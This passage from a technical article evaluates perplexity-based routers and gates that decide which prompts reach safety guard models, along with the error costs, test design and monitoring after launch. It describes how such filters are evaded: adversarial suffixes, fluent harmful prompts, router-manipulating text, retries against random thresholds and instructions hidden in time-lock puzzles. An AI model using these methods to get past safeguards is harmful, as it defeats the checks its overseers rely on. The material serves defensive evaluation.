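The detector's advantage disappeared for unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the detector's average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. A more sensitive setting gave the detector a lead of only 0.02 to 0.03. The scores were low partly because each test compared just one family of 100 to 312 attacks with the harmless prompts, which made false alarms count for more. AUROCs, which do not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, stayed close to 0.9 for both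 methods at the sensitive setting.

None of the five families was designed to evade this detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to create suffixes that cause smaller changes in entropy. The results therefore show that the detector improves on perplexity against attackers who prepared for perplexity, but they don't show how well it would work if attackers prepared for this detector.

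### Using the detector as a gate

Running a guard model on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried their detector as a gate. The system runs the guard only if the detector's score is high enough, and otherwise treats the prompt as harmless. They tested this on 16,573 harmless prompts and 724 with adversarial suffixes.

At the thresholds with the best F1 scores, the gate reduced calls by 22% for the first version of Llama Guard and 17% for the second. Higher thresholds reduced calls by 42% and 34% with almost the same F1 scores, but the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82% for the first version and from 67% to 65% for the second. Windowed perplexity reduced calls by only 18% and 14% under the same selection rule.

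These figures cover only attacks with optimised suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary and malicious requests have similar entropies until a suffix begins. A plainly worded harmful request would therefore tend to score low and skip the guard that might have caught it. The gate could thus make a system less safe against the simplest kind of misuse, whatever it saves on suffix attacks.

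Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit on filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They show that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic way to hide a message so that it is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, while the faster filter cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

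Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, and the theorem does not show how often a real filter would fail. Encoded requests are a milder practical example of the same problem. A model may decode and follow a request that a filter using less compute cannot decode and therefore cannot judge.

### Protecting the router's choice

Zhang, Xu and colleagues developed RerouteGuard to protect routers that choose between models. It is a small text encoder trained on ordinary questions and on questions with text added to manipulate a router. It compares each new prompt with four ordinary ones, decides whether it belongs to the same class as each of them, and blocks it if most comparisons classify it as adversarial. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

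The comparisons were important. A classifier trained to judge each prompt by itself wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

The table shows how often added text still sent simple questions to the more expensive model when the router was based on the language model BERT. An optimiser with access to the router's scores generated the unreadable text, and a language model generated the readable text.

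| Defence | Unreadable text | Readable text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 34% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 48% | 47% |
| Majority vote of four routers | 99% | 100% |
| RerouteGuard | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity filter missed all the readable additions because they barely changed the score. On a set of open-ended questions, they raised average perplexity from 49 to 52, while the unreadable additions raised it to 331. Llama Guard stopped about half the attacks but also flagged about half of the ordinary questions, so its performance was close to chance.

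RerouteGuard wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary prompts on average, and about 4% of genuinely complex questions. However, its training examples came from the same three attack methods as the test examples. When attacks used RerouteGuard's output as feedback, attackers who could see only scores never succeeded, but those with full access to the router succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. These tests left out the readable attacks, which are closest to what a person would write. The defence tests were also about wasted computation, so they do not show how well RerouteGuard would stop a harmful prompt from reaching a weaker model.

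### Secrecy, randomness and several scores

Keeping the router's design secret can make an attack harder to prepare. Zhang, Xiong and Mao took text that forced false alarms on Llama Guard 3 and tried it on other models. The text caused 66% of safe requests to fail on the closely related Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Secrecy therefore helps most when the hidden model differs from any model the attacker can test.

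Keeping the scoring model secret helps less with perplexity, because ordinary text that is predictable to one model tends to be predictable to others. Boreiko and colleagues found that even their simple token-pair score correlated well with Llama 2's perplexity on natural text. A fluent prompt that has low perplexity under a public model will probably have low perplexity under a secret one.

Randomizing the threshold has a similar weakness. If a router picks a new perplexity threshold between 500 and 1,500 for each prompt, a fluent request with a perplexity of 30 always passes. An attacker whose prompt has a perplexity within that range can try again, unless the service limits repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 97%.

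Changing the prompt at random before checking it can disrupt an optimised string, but it also damages ordinary text. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao applied this defence to guard models, attackers found it harder to force false alarms. But the guards then caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe prompts in normal use and wrongly flagged more than 10% of the safe ones.

Adding scores helps only if they use different information. The majority vote of four routers failed because the same added text caused errors in most of them. In Boreiko and colleagues' test on Llama 2, every attack adapted to the windowed perplexity filter also passed a filter on the whole prompt. A builder gains more by combining perplexity with a check that uses other information, such as a guard model that classifies text by its meaning or a classifier that compares an agent's proposed action with the user's request. Each of these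 can fail against an attacker who prepares for it, so Shi and colleagues recommend defences at every layer of a system, from the model's training to the application and the hardware that runs it.

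## Testing a router before relying on it

After choosing a score and a rule, a builder still has to test whether the router's correct decisions outweigh its mistakes. The builder needs to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake and what traffic to assume before seeing the results, because choosing these afterwards can make almost any router look acceptable.

### A cost for each mistake

A router that chooses among several safeguards can make many kinds of error, and plain accuracy weights them all equally. The builder should write down how harmful each kind is. In this invented table, harm is measured relative to giving a crisis response to someone with an ordinary question, which counts as 1.

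| Prompt needs | Router gives ordinary answer | Router gives crisis response | Router refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Crisis response | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Refusal | 30 | 2 | 0 |

Refusing a person in crisis is nearly as bad as missing the crisis, because the person gets no help either way. Suppose the posterior probabilities for a message are 90% ordinary, 8% crisis and 2% refusal. An ordinary answer then has an expected loss of 2.2 (0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 30), compared with 3.0 for a refusal and 0.94 for a crisis response, so the crisis response is the best choice even though the message is probably ordinary.

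Errors can harm the provider too. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has brought multiple mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the error weights Google DeepMind used for a real system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Google DeepMind chose the probes' thresholds by giving a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and 5 to the share of attacks missed. Because these weights apply to rates, they already account for attacks being rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count about 100 times as much as one false alarm. In the final evaluation, false alarms on harmless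 security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2.

One setting may not suit every use. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which evaluates monitors for AI agents that do security testing, recommends two settings. One keeps detection high at low cost, and the other catches as many violations as possible without raising too many false flags. The second setting sends more legitimate actions to human reviewers, who may tire and start approving everything.

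Disagreement among labellers also limits how well a test set can compare routers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether responses to people in distress were desirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A builder should have several people label each difficult prompt, because a small difference between two routers is weak evidence that one is better if the labellers disagree more than the routers do.

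### From error rates to numbers of people

The next step is to apply the error rates to realistic traffic. In this example, a service receives a million prompts, 0.5% of them need a safeguard, and the router catches 95% of those. The false-alarm rate is 38.4%, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' likelihood ratio produced on short assistant requests.

| Prompts | Number | Diverted by the router |
|---|---|---|
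| Need a safeguard | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Ordinary | 995,000 | 382,080 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 386,830 |

The router diverts about 387,000 prompts, and about 1.2% of them need diverting. For half of the diverted prompts to need it, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 80, to about 0.48%. The traffic figures are assumptions, so a builder should repeat the calculation with measured ones.

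Some real rates are much lower than 0.5%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.05%, about one in 800 diverted prompts would come from someone who needed the crisis response.

Benchmarks tend to hide this because harmful examples are common in them. On a test set split evenly between ordinary prompts and prompts that need a safeguard, the same router's flags would be right 71% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) therefore calculates the share of correct flags assuming that 8% of cases are bad, which is 16 times the rate assumed here. It required monitors to miss at most 25% of the bad cases and to be right in at least 70% of their flags, and none of the models it tested met both conditions.

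*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instead sets a limit on false alarms and reports how much misuse a monitor catches within that limit. Its 10% limit would still allow 99,500 false alarms in the example, so a builder should base the limit on how many checks the service can handle.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. The monitor raised at least one flag in 59% of the episodes in which the agent had done nothing wrong. If a router had a false-alarm rate of 38.4% per message, and its errors were independent, it would be triggered at least once in 91% of ordinary five-message conversations.

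### Test sets that a confound cannot win

A router can do well on a test just because the groups of prompts differ in length, complexity or language. Suppose 80 of 100 crisis messages are short and 80 of 100 ordinary ones are long. A score that only separated short messages from long ones would have an AUROC of 0.80. If the builder keeps 20 short and 20 long messages from each group, that score's AUROC falls to 0.5.

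*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) applied this method to scores computed from a language model's internal representations. Saghir sorted texts into bands by number of tokens, drew equal numbers of ordinary and anomalous texts from each band, and averaged the AUROC over several draws. One score's AUROC for detecting spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530. Another's rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so a difference in length can also hide a useful signal. The method makes the test smaller and less representative, and one of the spam analyses kept only 30% of the texts.

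A builder also has to decide in advance whether high or low scores count as suspicious. In Saghir's length-matched test on hate speech, distance from ordinary text had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. Reversing the ranking would raise 0.444 to 0.556, but a builder would need the labels to know to reverse it.

Complexity can be matched in the same way, using bands of compressed size per byte. Running a blind baseline, a method with no access to the model under test, is a useful check on the result. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied such baselines to identifying a model's training data. On eight published test sets, the baselines beat the best methods that used the model, because the training and non-training text came from different sources. *Dataset Inference for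 Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing the target model with one trained on entirely different data.

Blind baselines for a router could use only the prompt's length, only its compressed size, or only its perplexity under an unrelated model. If one of them does almost as well as the router, the test set has to be rebuilt before anyone can use it to judge the router.

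Matching by language has to include dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared texts in Standard American English with versions in other dialects. Perplexity was typically 4.92 times as high for Singapore English, 3.99 times for Indian English and 1.46 times for Chicano English. At the Singapore English ratio, a prompt with a perplexity of 25 in Standard American English would have a perplexity of 123 in Singapore English, above the cut-off of 100 used in the first example of a threshold router.

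*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether a filter penalises a dialect specifically or any unusual text. It added random typos to standard English prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by embeddings. If a filter flags the dialect prompts more often than the prompts with typos, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference.

Testers should also report results separately for each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that the safeguards of two models were generally slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese. An average over mostly English prompts could hide this difference.

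### Whole categories held out

Even a well-matched test is too easy if its prompts come from the same collections as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of language models using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

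One reason for the drop is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Yet the drop also occurred in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

A test can also hold out prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in whole code repositories. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. Whole-prompt perplexity also averages over tokens, so it needs the same test.

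The threshold has to stay fixed during these tests. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a change in the kind of prompt made fixed thresholds unreliable before it disrupted the ranking. A builder should therefore report how many false alarms the fixed threshold produced, as well as the AUROC.

### False floors

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much testing on held-out categories changes the evaluation of a safety router. Their routers predict from a request's text how likely each of several language models is to give a harmful answer, then send the request to the model with the lowest predicted risk.

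The main corpora were HELM Safety, HarmBench, AgentDojo (simulated agent tasks with injected instructions) and a set of attacks hidden in skills that agents load. The most detailed results come from 393 HELM requests in seven categories, answered by 44 models.

A router is only worth having if it beats sending every request to one good model. Bhatti and Vaddina compared two ways of choosing that model. The honest baseline is the model that gives the fewest harmful answers on the training data. The in-sample baseline is the model that gives the fewest on the test data, and nobody can identify it before deployment. The selection cost is the difference between their rates of harmful answers.

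On the HELM requests, the selection cost was 0.3 to 3.0 additional harmful answers per 100 requests under random splits, and 4.5 to 11.3 with whole categories held out. The table shows the share of harmful answers in the held-out test.

| Models to choose from | In-sample baseline | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

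The router appears to do worse than the in-sample baseline and better than the honest one. But almost all of its average gain over the honest baseline came from sometimes picking a better single model, not from routing different requests to different models. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, the router sent every held-out request to the same model that the honest baseline had chosen, and the median difference between them was zero.

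Under random splits, the router beat even the in-sample baseline. It predicted harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.651 when categories were held out and 0.526 for a baseline that used only length. The random split is the fair test for a service that always gets the same kinds of requests, but a safety router is mostly needed for requests its builder did not foresee.

The size of the effect varies widely. Only three of the seven safety corpora met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and the effect was large only on the HELM requests. With all 44 models and held-out categories, it was 0.113 when either of two automated judges could mark an answer as harmful, but 0.012 when the GPT judge decided alone.

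These routers use text features instead of likelihood, and they choose a model instead of a safeguard, so their percentages do not apply to a likelihood router. The testing method still does. A builder should fix the cut-off, the priors, the window length and the baseline before testing on the held-out categories. The fair baseline for a safeguard router is the best single policy, such as running the same guard model on every prompt.

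The drop in accuracy may also carry over, at least to a comparison router, which learns from examples what a crisis or a dangerous request looks like. A new kind of crisis can fit none of its models. A threshold router fitted only to ordinary prompts doesn't learn categories of harmful prompts, but new kinds of ordinary requests can still push its false alarms far above the planned rate. This could happen, for example, when a new feature lets users paste in code.

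### The competitors

The builder should compare the router with a trained classifier and with the strongest available check applied to every prompt. The trained classifier should need as little extra computation as the likelihood score. Activation probes qualify because they also reuse the computation of the model that answers. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same requests, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

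Anthropic has tested both alternatives to likelihood-based routing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first ran a strong classifier on every exchange to stop people from obtaining information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They later put a probe in front of a newer classifier.

| System | Computation, relative to the previous system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
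|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on every exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Probe first, classifier on escalated exchanges | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

There were too few vulnerabilities to show which system was more robust. But the second system used about one-fortieth of the compute, and its probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic. OpenAI also uses a trained first stage. *Exstill* (2026) describes its protection against biological misuse as a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. A likelihood router should be compared with systems like these. Its main advantage over them is that setting a threshold requires no harmful examples.

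The comparison is fair only if all the methods have the same, or nearly the same, false-alarm rate. In Fomin's tests, a detector called Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Results for each kind of request matter as much as the average. At false-alarm rates of 3% to 4%, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests and 29% of jailbreaks, while Fomin's probe caught 65% and 60%.

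The comparison should also count harmful answers, because blocking attacks that the model would have refused adds little protection. Luo and colleagues tested a filter based on a model's attention patterns against 100 disguised harmful requests. Without the filter, 27 of them succeeded. The filter blocked only 4 of those 27, along with 31 of the 73 that would have failed anyway.

Speed and memory need to be tested the same way. Wang and colleagues measure the whole system's response time and peak memory with and without the guardrail, and report the difference. For a comparison router, that difference would include the memory needed to keep every scoring model loaded.

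### What a gate misses for good

When a cheap score acts as a gate, as in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' test, the guard model cannot correct the score's misses.

In the million-prompt example, we now assume that the guard catches 90% of the prompts that need a safeguard, whether or not the score flags them. The guard could check only the prompts that the score flags. Alternatively, it could check every prompt, with a second, slower check for flagged prompts that it has passed. We also assume that this second check catches half of what the guard missed.

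| Design | Guard checks | Second checks | Caught, of 5,000 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on every prompt | 1,000,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Score gates the guard | 386,830 | 0 | 4,275 | 725 |
| Score adds a second check | 1,000,000 | about 383,000 | about 4,738 | about 262 |

The gate avoids 613,170 guard checks but misses 225 more people or dangerous requests. *StepShield* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, puts the cost of one check by a small language model at $0.0003. At that price the gate would save $184, or about 82 cents for each additional miss. Given the cost table, few services would accept a missed crisis to save that amount.

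Even this calculation favours the gate, because it assumes that the score catches 95% of every kind of prompt. A perplexity gate misses plainly worded requests far more often than gibberish. If it caught only 40% of the 5,000 prompts, the guard could catch at most 1,800. The saving is not always large either, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues' gate avoided only 17% to 22% of guard calls.

A gate can work well when its first stage is good at detecting harm. Kramár and colleagues cleared requests with very low probe scores, flagged those with very high ones and sent the rest to Gemini. This system missed fewer attacks than Gemini alone and used Gemini for less than 10% of requests. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They could tolerate the false alarms because a flag led to another check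 rather than a refusal.

Their probe and classifier also made less similar errors than two classifiers did, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. Before using likelihood as a gate, a builder should count how many prompts that the guard correctly flags would be let through by the gate. The count should include attacks written to get past the gate, since an attacker would have only one score to beat.

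If the score can only add checks, a bad score wastes money but removes no protection. The extra checks still have to be affordable. With a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 38.4%, the score would flag 54,500 prompts, a share close to the one Anthropic's probe escalated.

### Signs of failure in use

The last test before launch is to run the router on live traffic without letting it act. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month to measure how often their system would have refused. After launch, operators can find several kinds of problems in the router's logs.

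| Sign in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Flags jump or vanish after a change of model, tokenizer or prompt template | The old cut-off does not fit the new scores |
| Flag rates differ widely by language, dialect or message length | The score is measuring wording |
| Reviewers confirm a shrinking share of flags | A new kind of ordinary traffic has arrived |
| The guard model catches prompts with very familiar scores | Fluent harmful requests are passing the router |
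| Nearly every prompt goes to one safeguard | The priors or one model's likelihoods outweigh everything else |
| An account rewords the same prompt until it passes | Someone is probing the router, or a frustrated user is trying to get round a false alarm |

The total number of flags is a poor measure of danger, because most flags come from ordinary prompts. In the example, doubling the number of prompts that need a safeguard would raise the total by less than 1%. Similarly, in *StepShield*'s tests, raising the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps that the first stage escalated only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

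The router's confidence is no better as a warning of failure. Luo and colleagues cite safety classifiers whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to chance while their average confidence fell by only 14%.

Missed prompts are the hardest failures to find. In the example, the router cleared 613,170 prompts and 250 of them were misses, about one in 2,450. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewing disagreements, such as cleared prompts that the guard flagged or that led to a user complaint, is more efficient. This is another reason to keep the guard running on every prompt, or at least on a random share of those a gate clears.

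Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the prompts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict when a guardrail is wrong. On kinds of data they had not trained on, the most consistent of these models were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than simply assuming the guardrail is always right. They helped less with guardrails that were already accurate.

After any update, the builder should run the old and new versions on the same logged prompts and compare the results case by case. A router that now catches 4,800 prompts instead of 4,750 may have gained 250 and lost 200. *STRAL* (2026) reports such losses in an adapted system for screening security alerts. The adapted version caught more of the important alerts overall, but it missed some that the old one had caught and added 2,117 false alarms.
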